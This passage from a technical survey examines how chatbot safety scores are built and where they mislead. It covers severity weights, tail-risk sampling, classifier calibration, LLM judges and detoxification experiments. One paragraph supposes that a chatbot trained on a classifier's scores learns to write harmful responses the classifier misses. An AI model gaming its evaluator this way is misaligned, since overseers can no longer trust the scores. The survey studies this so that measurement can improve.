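| Self-harm | 52.9% | 23.5% | 0.16 | 0.63 |
| Sexual crime | 75.7% | 16.2% | 0.12 | 0.52 |

Attacks succeeded more often against DeepMath-Zero than against Gemini on all five topics, yet DeepMath-Zero's average toxicity was lower on all five. Subtracting mean toxicity from 1 would give DeepMath-Zero a safety score of 77% and Gemini a score of 37%, even though attacks succeeded 72% of the time against DeepMath-Zero and 42% against Gemini.

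Chen and colleagues describe the toxicity score as a likelihood in one place and a measure of severity in another. Perspective's score is a likelihood, so DeepMath-Zero's low scores don't show that its failures were mild. If its instructions were calmly worded, that would explain its low scores, but not Gemini's high ones. Gemini may have named crimes when refusing to help with them, which could raise its toxicity scores, but Chen and colleagues did not test this.

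### Weighting responses by severity

The simplest repair multiplies each threat score by a severity weight $s(y_n)$ before averaging:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} g(y_n)\,s(y_n)$$

If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary average threat score. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SciHazard*, use a more elaborate version for 2,400 hazardous questions from 12 fields, including chemistry, medicine and law. The harm score of one answer is

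$$D = H \cdot R \cdot \frac{E + N}{8}$$

$H$ is the severity of the question, from 1 to 5. $R$ is 0 if the chatbot refuses and 1 if it answers. $E$ and $N$ both range from 1 to 4. $E$ measures how completely someone could carry out the answer's instructions, and $N$ measures how much the answer adds to what is easy to find in public. An answer to a level-4 question with $E = 3$ and $N = 2$ scores $4 \times 5/8 = 2.5$. The maximum is 5, and higher scores are worse.

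Splitting harm into parts made human ratings more consistent. Three PhD candidates rated answers to 173 questions. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance), was 0.57 for a single harmfulness rating, 0.81 for $E$ and 0.77 for $N$. Each answer took about an hour and a half to rate. The automated version is faster, but it has a language model write a ten-item checklist for every question and run web searches on up to ten claims in every answer, which removes much of the price advantage that made classifier scores attractive.

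The weights are also open to dispute. In this formula, a level-5 (catastrophic) question counts five times as much as a level-1 question. Suppose chatbot X fully answers ten level-1 questions, chatbot Y fully answers one level-5 question, and both refuse everything else. X's total is 10 and Y's is 5, so Y looks safer. If each level counted ten times as much as the one below, X's total would still be 10 but Y's would be 10,000, so X would look safer. The choice of scale depends on how many minor harms someone would accept to avoid a major one, so no measurement can show which scale is right.

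A severity-weighted average can also hide rare but severe failures when a chatbot refuses most questions. OpenAI's o3 had the lowest mean harm score of the 31 systems that Li and colleagues tested, 0.60, because it refused 82% of the questions. The answers it did give averaged 3.37, the second highest of all. GPT-5.4 refused only 19% and had a higher overall mean, 1.44, but its answers averaged 1.78, the lowest among the 19 standard language models. The comparison between the two models' answers is not exact, because they answered different sets of questions. The severity of a model's answers matters because the model may refuse less often when a developer builds it into a larger system. A research agent based on o3 refused 45% of the questions, and its mean harm score was 1.60.

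### How many users meet a harmful response

A harmful share of 0.1% gives a safety score of 99.9%. If a user reads 100 responses and each is harmful independently with probability 0.001, the chance of meeting at least one harmful response is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{100} = 0.095,$$

or 9.5%. After 1,000 responses it is 63%.

Clustering changes this a great deal. Suppose 10,000 users read 100 responses each, which makes a million responses, of which 1,000 are harmful:

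| How the harmful responses fall | Users who meet at least one | Harmful responses per affected user |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | about 950 (9.5%) | about 1 |
| In 100 users' conversations | 100 (1%) | 10 |
| In 10 users' conversations | 10 (0.1%) | 100 |

The safety score is 99.9% in every row. For insults, the first row may be the worst, since it affects the most people. For encouragement of self-harm, the last row could be far worse, because ten people receive only harmful replies, even without counting harm that builds over turns.

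The average gives the correct total of 1,000 in every row, whether or not the responses are independent. A company that wants to know how many harmful responses its moderators will have to handle needs only the average. To learn how many users are affected, it must also record which responses went to the same user.

Risk can also vary between one user's prompts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the general formula

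$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - p_i)$$

for the chance that at least one of $n$ prompts draws a harmful response, where $p_i$ is the probability for prompt $i$. If 99 of a user's 100 prompts carry no risk and the last has a probability of 0.1, the result is 10%, close to the 9.5% for evenly spread risk. Concentrating the risk in a few prompts therefore makes little difference to a user who sends them all, whereas concentrating it in a few users makes a large one.

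Even tiny probabilities matter for a popular chatbot. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) points out that a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, produce one harmful output a day on average. The safety score would be 99.9999%, and a developer who checked 10,000 random responses would have a 99% chance of finding no harmful ones. Finding none in 10,000 is also compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a harmful share of up to 0.03%, or 300 harmful responses a day.

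### Scoring the worst of 25 responses

One way to make rare failures visible is to draw several responses to each prompt and score the worst. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, introduced two such measures, at a time when language models mostly continued a given text. They took the first halves of 100,000 sentences from the web, had each model write 25 continuations of each, and scored these with Perspective API. With $m$ prompts and $y_{ij}$ for the $j$-th continuation of prompt $i$, the expected maximum toxicity is

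$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_{1 \le j \le 25} g(y_{ij})$$

and the toxicity probability is the proportion of prompts for which at least one continuation scores 0.5 or more:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\Bigl[\max_{1 \le j \le 25} g(y_{ij}) \ge 0.5\Bigr]$$

For GPT-2 with non-toxic prompts, the expected maximum was 0.51. The toxicity probability was 0.48, meaning that nearly half of these prompts led to at least one continuation that Perspective rated more likely toxic than not.

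Both measures depend on the number of continuations, because a larger set has more chances to contain a bad one. Without any prompt, GPT-2's expected maximum was 0.44 over 25 continuations and 0.65 over 100. This can distort comparisons between methods tested with different numbers of continuations. When Gehman and colleagues compared methods for making GPT-2 less toxic, they drew 10 continuations per prompt for a slow method called PPLM and 25 for the others. PPLM had the lowest expected maximum on both toxic and non-toxic prompts, but some of that advantage probably comes from drawing fewer continuations.

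A maximum is also noisier than an average, because one false alarm among 25 scores can determine it. It can also miss risk that the average would include. Suppose a prompt leads to 25 responses with calibrated scores of 0.02 each. The maximum is 0.02 and no response reaches 0.5, but if the responses are independent, the chance that at least one is harmful is $1 - 0.98^{25}$, or about 40%. With calibrated scores, the product formula for exposure is a better guide than the maximum.

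### A rare topic among ordinary prompts

The overall harmful share is a weighted average over topics,

$$\pi = \sum_k w_k\,\pi_k,$$

where $w_k$ is the proportion of prompts on topic $k$ and $\pi_k$ the harmful share among the responses to them. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 prompts ask how to make a weapon and the rest are ordinary chat. Chatbot A answers all ten weapons questions and is otherwise harmless. Chatbot B refuses all ten but insults the user in ten ordinary chats. Both have a safety score of 99%.

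If weapons questions later fall to one in 10,000 prompts, A's score rises to 99.99%, although A still answers every one of them. The score can therefore rise because users ask different questions. Weighting by actual use is right for estimating how many harmful responses users receive today, but it is a poor guide to what happens when someone asks for a weapon.

Worst-group reporting gives the score of the weakest topic instead:

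$$S_{\min} = \min_k\,(1 - \pi_k)$$

This is 0% for A and 99% for B. Giving every category equal weight, as Sun and colleagues do, helps less, because a chatbot that failed every prompt in one of their 14 categories and none elsewhere would still score 93%.

The choice of summary affects results on real models. Chen and colleagues compared reasoning models with the models they were built from on ten safety tasks. The reasoning models were 2.9 points worse on the mean of the tasks, 8.2 points worse on the three weakest tasks and 11.3 points worse on the single weakest. A reader who saw only the mean would think the problem much smaller than it is on the weakest tasks.

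Worst-group scores are noisy because each group contains fewer responses, and taking the minimum tends to pick out groups that did badly by chance. If a chatbot is truly 90% safe on each of ten topics and a developer tests 100 responses per topic, the lowest score will be around 85% on average. The result also depends on the choice of groups. If A's ten weapons questions shared a "chemistry" group with 90 harmless questions, the group's score would be 90% instead of 0%.

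Risk can vary widely even within a narrow topic. Angell and colleagues used a language model to reword each of 309 harmful queries in 25 ways, none of them meant to trick the chatbot. For one query about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the probability of a harmful response from Qwen2.5-7B was 0.0002 with the original wording and 0.45 with the riskiest rewording.

### Estimating rare harmful outputs

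A chatbot that refuses a harmful query once may answer it on another attempt. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful queries to five small open models. For each query, they took each model's most predictable response and then drew 10,000 random ones. Llama-3.1-8B's most predictable response was harmful for 1.6% of the queries, but at least one of its random responses was harmful for 74.0%. For Olmo-3-7B the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. Llama-3.1-8B did better than Qwen2.5-7B with few samples per query but worse with more than 1,000.

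An LLM judge decided which responses were harmful, and its errors accumulate in such a test. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000 would flag at least one response for 63% of the queries even if the model never misbehaved. The judge's error rate was probably well below one in 10,000, at least on Olmo's responses, since Olmo's figure was only 17.9%. Some of the queries counted as failures may still be false alarms.

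Drawing 10,000 responses per query is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They make an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its internal activations that makes refusals less likely. They draw responses from this version and weight each harmful one by how much less likely the original model was to write it:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p_{\text{original}}(y_i)}{p_{\text{unsafe}}(y_i)}\,h(y_i)$$

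Here $k$ is the number of responses drawn and $h(y_i)$ is 1 if response $i$ is harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose the original model produces one harmful response with probability 0.0001 and the unsafe version produces it with probability 0.1. About 50 of 500 responses from the unsafe version will be this one, each with a weight of 0.001, so the estimate is $50 \times 0.001 / 500 = 0.0001$. A developer who drew 500 responses from the original model would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful response.

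The method's estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It requires access to the model's weights, which outsiders don't have for most commercial chatbots. This comparison was also weakest for very small probabilities, where the method is most useful, because 10,000 ordinary samples give only a rough estimate of a probability near 0.0001.

Jones and colleagues address a different problem, which is that users will send far more queries than a test set contains. They estimate each test query's probability $p$ of drawing the harmful behaviour and convert it to $-\log(-\log p)$. For the riskiest queries, this value rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries, so they fit a line to the ten highest values and extend it. Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of their tests on requests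 for dangerous chemical and biological information. Most of these tests used the probability of a fixed harmful text as a stand-in for harmful responses in general. The method also assumes that users will send the same kinds of queries as those in the test set.

For even rarer events, choosing an estimation method involves a value judgement. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, estimated probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion that a very small language model would produce a particular token. Their method was usually more accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more heavily, an older method that tends to overestimate could do better. They suggest that people auditing for catastrophic risks may prefer the method that tends to overestimate, even though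 it raises more false alarms.

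## How well classifier scores match human labels

An average threat score equals the share of responses that are harmful if the classifier is calibrated on the chatbot's responses. Researchers test calibration by having people label a sample of text and comparing the labels with the scores. In most of these tests, the scores separated harmful from harmless text fairly well but were poor estimates of probability. Some classifiers would have made a chatbot look less safe than it was, and others would have made it look safer. One widely used guard model erred in both directions, on different sets of responses.

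### What providers say their scores mean

Perspective API's documentation has described a comment's score as the likelihood that a reader would find it toxic. In its example, "You are an idiot" might score 0.8, meaning that "8 out of 10 people" would find it toxic. Toxic-bert is a model in Detoxify, Unitary's software library. When a user asked whether Detoxify's scores meant the same thing, a maintainer replied that they were probability scores similar to Perspective's and suggested 0.7 as a starting cutoff.

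OpenAI has changed how it describes the scores from its free moderation service. Earlier documentation, quoted in the forum thread *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, said that the scores "should not be interpreted as probabilities". OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) announced calibrated scores that "more accurately represent the probability" of a policy violation. OpenAI's current guide calls a score the model's "confidence" that the text falls into a category. It adds that OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model, so policies that rely on the scores "may need recalibration over time".

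According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw's technical documentation says that the company normalised Perspective's scores on a dataset in which half the texts were toxic. Because of base-rate shift, a score of 0.8 that is the correct probability on such data would correspond to only about 4% where 1% of texts are toxic. That is hard to reconcile with reading 0.8 as meaning that 8 out of 10 people would find the text toxic.

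Hartmann and colleagues also found that Perspective's public definition requires a toxic comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, but the instructions let annotators label a comment toxic for either reason alone.

### Perspective's scores on election tweets

Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, tested whether Perspective's scores worked as probabilities. They collected 8.93 million tweets that mentioned or replied to candidates in the UK's 2017 general election. To cover the whole range of scores, they sampled 1,000 tweets, 50 from each of 20 bands (0 to 0.05, 0.05 to 0.10 and so on). Five trained annotators labelled every tweet using Perspective's definition, without seeing the scores, and the majority decided the label.

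The researchers then fitted a curve that gives the probability of a toxic label at each score. At a score of 0.7, the probability was about 0.2. The curves for the five individual annotators were also well below the raw scores. The gap is wider if the score is meant to be the share of people who find a text toxic. If each annotator had a 70% chance of calling a tweet toxic, a majority of five would do so 84% of the time, compared with the fitted probability of about 20%.

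Jigsaw's normalisation could account for much of this gap. If a score of 0.7 correctly gives a 70% chance that a text is toxic on evenly split data, the same score corresponds to about a 20% chance where about 10% of texts are toxic. Vidgen and colleagues did not test this explanation, and political tweets may also differ from Perspective's training data in other ways.

Averaging the raw scores would have badly underestimated safety on this sample. The researchers drew the tweets evenly across the range of scores, so the average score is about 0.5 and the safety score is about 50%. Even the strictest annotator called only 103 of the 1,000 tweets toxic, leaving 89.7% safe. The error would be different on ordinary tweets, where high scores are much rarer. Only 10 of the 3,700 tweets sent to one candidate, Ivan Lewis, scored above 0.7.

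Vidgen and colleagues tested the recalibration by fitting the curve on 80% of the labelled tweets and applying it to the rest. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a toxic tweet and 0 for any other. Lower scores are better. For a tweet given a probability of 0.7, the squared difference is 0.09 if the tweet is toxic and 0.49 if it is not. Recalibration lowered the Brier score from 0.25, which is what a program would get by answering 0.5 every time, to 0.06.

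Much of that fall probably comes from lowering the scores overall. If 6% of the tweets were toxic, giving every tweet a score of 0.06 would also produce a Brier score of about 0.06. The recalibrated scores are more useful than a constant score because Perspective already ranked the tweets well, and recalibration leaves the ranking essentially unchanged. A randomly chosen toxic tweet had about a 90% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen non-toxic one.

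Vidgen and colleagues also make a case for averaging. If fifty tweets each have a 0.2 probability of being toxic, about 10 of them should be toxic. Summing the probabilities gives 10, while a cutoff of 0.5 counts none. Results from cutoffs were also unstable for candidates who received few tweets. Lewis had two toxic tweets at a cutoff of 0.8 and ten at 0.7, and the choice of cutoff also changed when the abuse seemed to occur. For Diane Abbott, who received 126,000 tweets, a cutoff of 0.8 and the recalibrated probabilities gave similar timelines. They therefore prefer sums of probabilities to cutoffs, but only for calibrated scores, because summing the raw ones would overstate the amount of abuse.

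Their curve applies to tweets from 2017 and to a version of Perspective that Jigsaw has since retrained. Using it to convert the scores of a chatbot's responses today could introduce a new error.

### Expected calibration error

Audits of guard models usually report the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy. Confidence here means confidence in the verdict. A threat score of 0.9 is an "unsafe" verdict with confidence 0.9, and a threat score of 0.1 is a "safe" verdict with the same confidence. The auditor sorts the verdicts into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by confidence and calculates

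$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|,$$

where $|B_m|$ is the number of verdicts in a bin, $\text{acc}(B_m)$ the proportion of them that are correct, and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ their average confidence.

The absolute value removes the direction of the error, so ECE does not tell a developer whether a safety score is too high or too low. Because the bins mix "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts, it does not even limit the size of the error. Here are three invented sets of 100 responses:

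| Threat scores and labels | ECE | Safety score | Safe share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All score 0.9; 70 are harmful | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| All score 0.1; 30 are harmful | 20% | 90% | 70% |
| 50 score 0.9, all harmful; 50 score 0.1, 10 harmful | 0% | 50% | 40% |

In the last row, 90 of the 100 verdicts are correct and all have confidence 0.9, so the ECE is zero, but the safety score is still ten points too high. If the auditor sorted responses into bins by threat score instead of confidence, and compared each bin's average threat score with its share of harmful responses, the resulting error would be an upper limit on the error in the safety score.

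Liu and colleagues measured the expected calibration error (ECE) of nine guard models on twelve public datasets. Average ECE on the four datasets that formed the main test on chatbot responses ranged from 11.4% for MD-Judge to 28.0% for a classifier built for the HarmBench safety benchmark. Most of the guards were overconfident. Most verdicts from Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, for instance, had a confidence above 90%. Between the first and third versions of Llama Guard, average ECE fell from 28.5% to 16.1% on users' prompts but rose slightly on responses, from 22.7% to 24.0%.

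Liu and colleagues also give false alarm and miss rates, which show the direction of the errors. Multiplying Llama Guard 3's rates by the number of safe and unsafe responses in each dataset gives the share it flagged:

| Dataset | Labelled harmful | Flagged by Llama Guard 3 | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 55% | 32% | 32.3% |
| SafeRLHF | 50% | 41% | 25.3% |
| HarmBench | 45% | 63% | 27.2% |
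| WildGuardMix | 17% | 14% | 11.1% |

The ECEs for BeaverTails and HarmBench are similar, but the errors go in opposite directions. On BeaverTails, the guard missed 46.0% of the harmful responses, and using the share of responses it left unflagged as a safety score would overstate safety by 24 points. On HarmBench, it flagged 35.3% of the harmless responses, and using the share left unflagged would understate safety by 18 points. These figures depend on a threshold, but averaging the guard's threat scores would probably give similar results because most of them are near 0 or 1.

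*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) found the same contrast between models. It asked six general language models whether to flag about 1,400 items from seven safety datasets, half of them harmful. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones. OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% of the harmless items and missed 54% of the harmful ones. If all the items had come from one chatbot, its safe share would be 50%, but Llama's flags would put it at about 11% and OLMo's at 72%. Despite its misses, OLMo had the lowest ECE of the five models in the main ranking. Many of the items are users' prompts or social media posts, so the figures for chatbot responses alone could differ.

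Newer guard models are not consistently better calibrated. Across seven sets of prompts and responses, *Safety Reconstructed* reports an average ECE of 9.5% for Llama Guard 3, 12.7% for Llama Guard 4 and 13.8% for the largest Qwen3Guard model. The paper's own model, LLaDA-Guard, had the lowest average, at 8.8%. Results for the same guard also vary between audits. WildGuard's ECE on BeaverTails was 23.2% in the audit by Liu and colleagues, but 12.7% in *Safety Reconstructed*.

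### The same guard on different chatbots

Liu and colleagues also measured ECE separately for responses from each of ten chatbots. Some of the prompts were jailbreaks, which are designed to get past a chatbot's refusals. Llama Guard's ECE was 10.5% on responses from Llama 2 and 49.4% on responses from Solar, another open model. WildGuard's ECE ranged from 9.2% to 37.3% across the ten chatbots.

Each figure is based on only 33 to 69 responses, and comparing the highest and lowest of ten noisy values exaggerates the range. Even so, a gap of 39 points is too large for chance alone to explain. Liu and colleagues suggest that guards trained on one model's responses generalise poorly to others. Llama Guard's low ECE on Llama 2 is consistent with this, since it was trained on responses from Llama models.

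Gaps like these call for caution when comparing chatbots, because a score whose bias differs between chatbots can rank them in the wrong order. However, a difference in ECE does not prove that a ranking is wrong. For example, a guard that misses half of all harmful responses, never flags a harmless one and is always certain has an ECE equal to half the harmful share. Its ECE is 10% for a chatbot with 20% harmful responses and 45% for one with 90%, but it still ranks them correctly, with safety scores of 90% and 55%. ECE may have been low for Llama 2 partly because it refused more often, and clear refusals are easy to classify. Liu and colleagues give this explanation for GPT-4, where all nine guards had an ECE of zero. To check a ranking, an auditor would need the average threat scores of harmful and harmless responses separately for each chatbot.

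### What temperature scaling repairs

Developers usually correct overconfidence with temperature scaling, which uses a temperature $T$ above 1 to pull scores towards 0.5, as in ShieldGemma's formula. They choose $T$ by fitting it to labelled examples.

Liu and colleagues fitted $T$ on a small set of prompts and applied it to all the other datasets. On responses, Llama Guard's average ECE fell from 22.7% to 19.4% and WildGuard's from 18.8% to 18.3%, while MD-Judge's rose from 11.4% to 14.5%. Fitting $T$ on examples from the dataset being tested worked better. On WildGuardMix responses, Llama Guard 3 had an ECE of 11.1% before scaling. The temperature fitted on the unrelated prompts raised this to 13.0%, but one fitted on 100 WildGuardMix examples lowered it to 8.6%. In Hu's tests, where the fitting and test items came from the same seven datasets, temperature scaling reduced the ECE of the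 six general models by factors of 2.8 to 6.0.

Temperature scaling leaves every score on the same side of 0.5, so it cannot correct a wrong verdict. It can also make a safety score worse. Hu fitted temperatures from 2.7 to 9.0 on data where half the items were harmful. Suppose every response from a chatbot scores 0.01 and 1% of the responses are harmful. A temperature of 2.7 turns each 0.01 into 0.15, so the safety score drops from a correct 99% to 85%. The lower ECE on balanced data would not reveal this error. Unlike temperature scaling, Platt scaling adds an offset that can move all the scores up or down, but the offset also depends on the data used to fit it.

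### LLM judges

An LLM judge can agree with people on most responses and still misestimate the share that are safe. *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on chatbots that accept spoken input, compares an LLM judge with human annotators on 500 responses. They agreed on 454, or 90.8%. Of the other 46, the judge wrongly flagged 43 as unsafe and missed 3 that were unsafe. Because most of its errors were in the same direction, the judge rated 54.8% of the responses safe, compared with 62.8% for the annotators. It often flagged harmless content because the topic was sensitive.

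Prompts written to provoke harmful responses cause more errors of this kind. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports an audit of 1,200 responses from 15 models. The sample deliberately included many responses on which two guard models disagreed. After weighting to correct for this, WildGuard matched the human labels 88.0% of the time and Qwen3Guard 89.6%. On two sets of adversarial prompts, WildGuard found at least 90.7% of each model's harmful responses, but only 58% to 60% of the responses it flagged were harmful. It therefore flagged at least one and a half times as many responses as were actually harmful.

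In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), four safety judges, including Llama Guard 3, performed on average only slightly better than chance. The researchers ran five kinds of attack on four open models and collected 6,642 human labels. The result differs from the 88% above at least partly because people labelled only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which removed most of the obvious refusals. It is strong evidence against trusting a judge on borderline responses to attacks, but it doesn't estimate a judge's accuracy on ordinary chat, where most responses are easier to classify.

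The choice of judge can reverse a comparison. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) tests a patch meant to restore models' safety after further training. Its three language-model judges all gave the same label on only 22.4% of items. When the researchers rescored the same responses with one judge at a time, the patch appeared to make some small models safer according to one judge and less safe according to another. They decided to use the majority vote of the three, which reduces the influence of a single outlying judge but cannot remove an error that the judges share.

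### Errors by language, dialect and identity

Some errors fall mainly on particular groups. Hartmann and colleagues gathered studies showing that Perspective disproportionately flags African-American English, LGBTQIA+ content and reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group use among themselves. Perspective also rates German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. It can also score abuse too low, as when it gave an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97.

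These differences affect safety scores. If a chatbot used the English insult in 100 responses, its total threat score would rise by 97. Using the Hindi insult 100 times would add only 10, so a chatbot that insults people in Hindi would look much safer. A chatbot that politely answers users in African-American English could get a worse safety score because of its dialect. If the two kinds of error cancel, the overall average may look accurate even though it would be wrong for both groups of users.

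Jigsaw has published examples of harmless sentences to which a "naively trained" classifier gave high scores. "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" scored 0.82, and a sentence defining the word "Muslim" scored 0.46. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* explains that this happened because most of the training comments that mentioned race, religion or gender were labelled toxic. The labels were largely correct, since people often use these words in attacks, but the classifier learned to treat the words themselves as evidence of toxicity. Jigsaw responded by adding text from Wikipedia articles, which it assumed to be harmless, to balance the examples.

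Classifiers also have trouble with text that quotes abuse to condemn it. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw's AI-powered toxic language detector is now processing 500 million requests daily* describes an audit by researchers at Oxford, the Alan Turing Institute and two other universities, in which Perspective classified only 15.6% to 18.4% of such text correctly. A chatbot could therefore lower its safety score by repeating a user's slur to explain why it is hurtful, much as a refusal can lower the score by naming the harmful request.

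Errors like these matter most when the differences between sources are small. Research in the AI Incident Database compared Perspective's scores with human ratings of incivility in the news. Perspective detected large differences between news sources, but it was misleading for mostly civil sources, for example when one was uncivil through sarcasm. Comparing two chatbots that rarely write anything harmful presents a similar problem.

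Some of these gaps have narrowed. OpenAI reported in 2024 that its new moderation model did better than the old one in 98% of the 40 languages tested and improved by 42% overall. But the published comparison measures how well the scores rank texts, so a score of 0.3 may not mean the same in Telugu as in English.

### Whose judgement the score represents

Even a perfectly calibrated score depends on whose labels it is calibrated to, and improving the classifier cannot remove disagreement between annotators. In the audit by Vidgen and colleagues, the five annotators had the same definition, extensive training and regular discussions, but one labelled 12 of the 1,000 tweets toxic and another labelled 103. Fleiss' kappa for the five was 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. If the tweets had been a chatbot's responses, 98.8% would have been safe by the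 most lenient annotator's labels and 89.7% by the strictest one's.

Some of the disagreement is related to people's backgrounds. For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people about comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan. Young adults, people who identify as LGBTQ+ and people who had experienced harassment were more likely to call a random comment toxic. Their labels would therefore tend to give a chatbot a lower safe share than the general public's labels would. This is a reason to recruit annotators who resemble the chatbot's users, particularly if many of those users belong to groups that often face harassment.

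Developers must also decide how to combine the labels. Suppose 30% of people would call each of a chatbot's 1,000 jokes harmful. A classifier calibrated to the share of people who object gives every joke a probability of 0.3, for a safety score of 70%. One calibrated to the majority label gives every joke a probability of 0, for a safety score of 100%. Both scores are correct, but the first is the chance that a randomly chosen reader would accept a randomly chosen joke, while the second is the share of jokes that most readers would accept.

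Majority votes discard the information needed to choose between these readings later. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* reports that Jigsaw published the individual annotations for a large set of comments so others could study disagreement among annotators. With individual labels and some information about the annotators, a developer could calibrate one classifier to several groups and publish a safety score for each.

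## What happens when the classifier is also a target, or changes

An audit tests one version of a classifier, usually on text chosen without its help. The audit's findings may no longer hold if a developer uses the classifier to pick a chatbot's training data or discard bad responses, and then scores the chatbot with the same classifier. They may also no longer hold after the company that runs the classifier retrains it.

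### Lowering a language model's toxicity scores

DeepMind researchers ran a detailed experiment on the first problem. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, tried to lower the toxicity scores of a language model with 1.4 billion parameters. It was not a chatbot. Like the GPT-2 that Gehman and colleagues tested, it continued a given text. They tried three methods, alone and combined:

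- **Training filter.** They scored the model's training documents with Perspective, removed those above a cutoff and trained a new model on the rest. A cutoff of 0.2 kept 85% of the documents, and a cutoff of 0.05 kept 22%.
- **Output filter.** The model wrote up to four continuations, and a separate classifier built on BERT, a small language model, scored them. The program returned the first continuation that scored below 0.01. If none did, it returned the one with the lowest score.
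- **Steering.** PPLM uses a small classifier to adjust the model's internal activations as it writes, so that toxic text becomes less likely.

Welbl and colleagues measured the results with Perspective on RealToxicityPrompts. These are the proportions of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations scored above 0.5:

| Method | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 87% |
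| Training filter (cutoff 0.05) | 17% | 41% |
| Output filter | 5% | 31% |
| PPLM | 25% | 76% |
| All three | 1% | 8% |

They then had people rate 300 continuations from each version of the model, with at least three raters per continuation. High Perspective scores had become rare, so they oversampled high-scoring continuations and weighted the ratings to correct for this. The methods also lowered the average human rating of toxicity, and versions with lower Perspective scores generally had lower human ratings.

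Among the continuations that Perspective scored highest, above 0.75, human raters found far fewer toxic than the scores implied, and the gap grew as the methods got stronger. After the strongest interventions, most of the continuations that Perspective rated as probably toxic were false alarms. The evidence is weakest for all three methods combined, because that version produced only three continuations above 0.75 for people to rate.

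### Why selection preserves the classifier's mistakes

Suppose a chatbot writes 1,000 draft responses, of which 100 are harmful. Classifier A flags 90 of the harmful drafts (90%) and 45 of the harmless ones (5%), and the developer discards all 135. Of the 865 that remain, 10 are harmful, so the harmful share has fallen from 10% to 1.2%.

That is a large improvement, but A now gives a threshold rate of zero. A misses every harmful response that remains, so it cannot measure the remaining harm or filter it out. Training a chatbot to get low scores from A could be worse than filtering. Filtering does not change the ten undetected responses, but a chatbot in training could learn to write more harmful responses that A misses.

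Now suppose the developer grades the 865 responses with classifier B, which has the same error rates as A but makes its mistakes independently. B flags 9 of the 10 harmful responses and about 43 of the 855 harmless ones. Only 17% of the flagged responses are harmful, compared with 67% of those that A flagged before the filtering. This is base-rate shift again, and it may explain much of what Welbl and colleagues found among high-scoring continuations. B's threshold rate of 6.0% is too high, but B's error rates have not changed, so the adjusted count still works:

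$$\frac{0.060 - 0.05}{0.90 - 0.05} \approx 0.012.$$

If B instead made the same mistakes as A, it would flag nothing, and grading with B would add no information. The value of a second classifier therefore depends on how much its errors differ from the first's.

Classifiers that learn from the same labels tend to share errors. Welbl and colleagues chose BERT for the output filter so that Perspective would not both filter outputs and score them. But they trained BERT on Civil Comments, which Jigsaw had labelled, and PPLM's classifier on the Jigsaw competition data that Unitary used for toxic-bert. If annotators of those datasets tended to label a harmless phrase toxic, all of these classifiers could learn to do the same. Lu and colleagues paired OpenAI's moderation tool with toxic-bert, which at least came from a different company.

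The correlations with human ratings give mixed evidence on how much accuracy a classifier loses when used as a filter. When Perspective was used to filter the training data at 0.05, its correlation fell from 0.49 to 0.30, while BERT's fell from 0.59 to 0.54. That fits the idea that filtering with a classifier makes that classifier less accurate. But when BERT was used to filter the outputs, its correlation was 0.62 and Perspective's was 0.35. With all three methods combined, both correlations were about where they had started. Each figure comes from about 300 texts, and a correlation can also fall because less toxic text remains to distinguish from the rest.

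### Effects on text about minority groups

Many of the false alarms involved words for minority groups. The word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of the original model's continuations and in 4.1% of those that scored above 0.5. After the strictest training filter, it appeared in 30.2% of the high-scoring ones. The share of high-scoring continuations containing "muslim" rose from 3.9% to 11.7%. One of the researchers read 50 continuations as a rough check and judged 32% to be false alarms, 34% toxic and 34% unclear. A developer who kept lowering the scores would increasingly remove harmless mentions of these groups.

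The training filter also made the model worse at predicting text, especially text about some groups. Welbl and colleagues measured this with loss, which is higher when a model predicts the next word less well. The original model had almost the same loss on Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors (3.414 and 3.412). Filtering raised both, but it raised the loss on female actors more. Of the ethnic groups they compared, the original model had the lowest loss on text about Hispanic Americans, and filtering raised that loss the most. Filtering also raised the loss more on tweets in African-American English than on tweets in white-aligned English.

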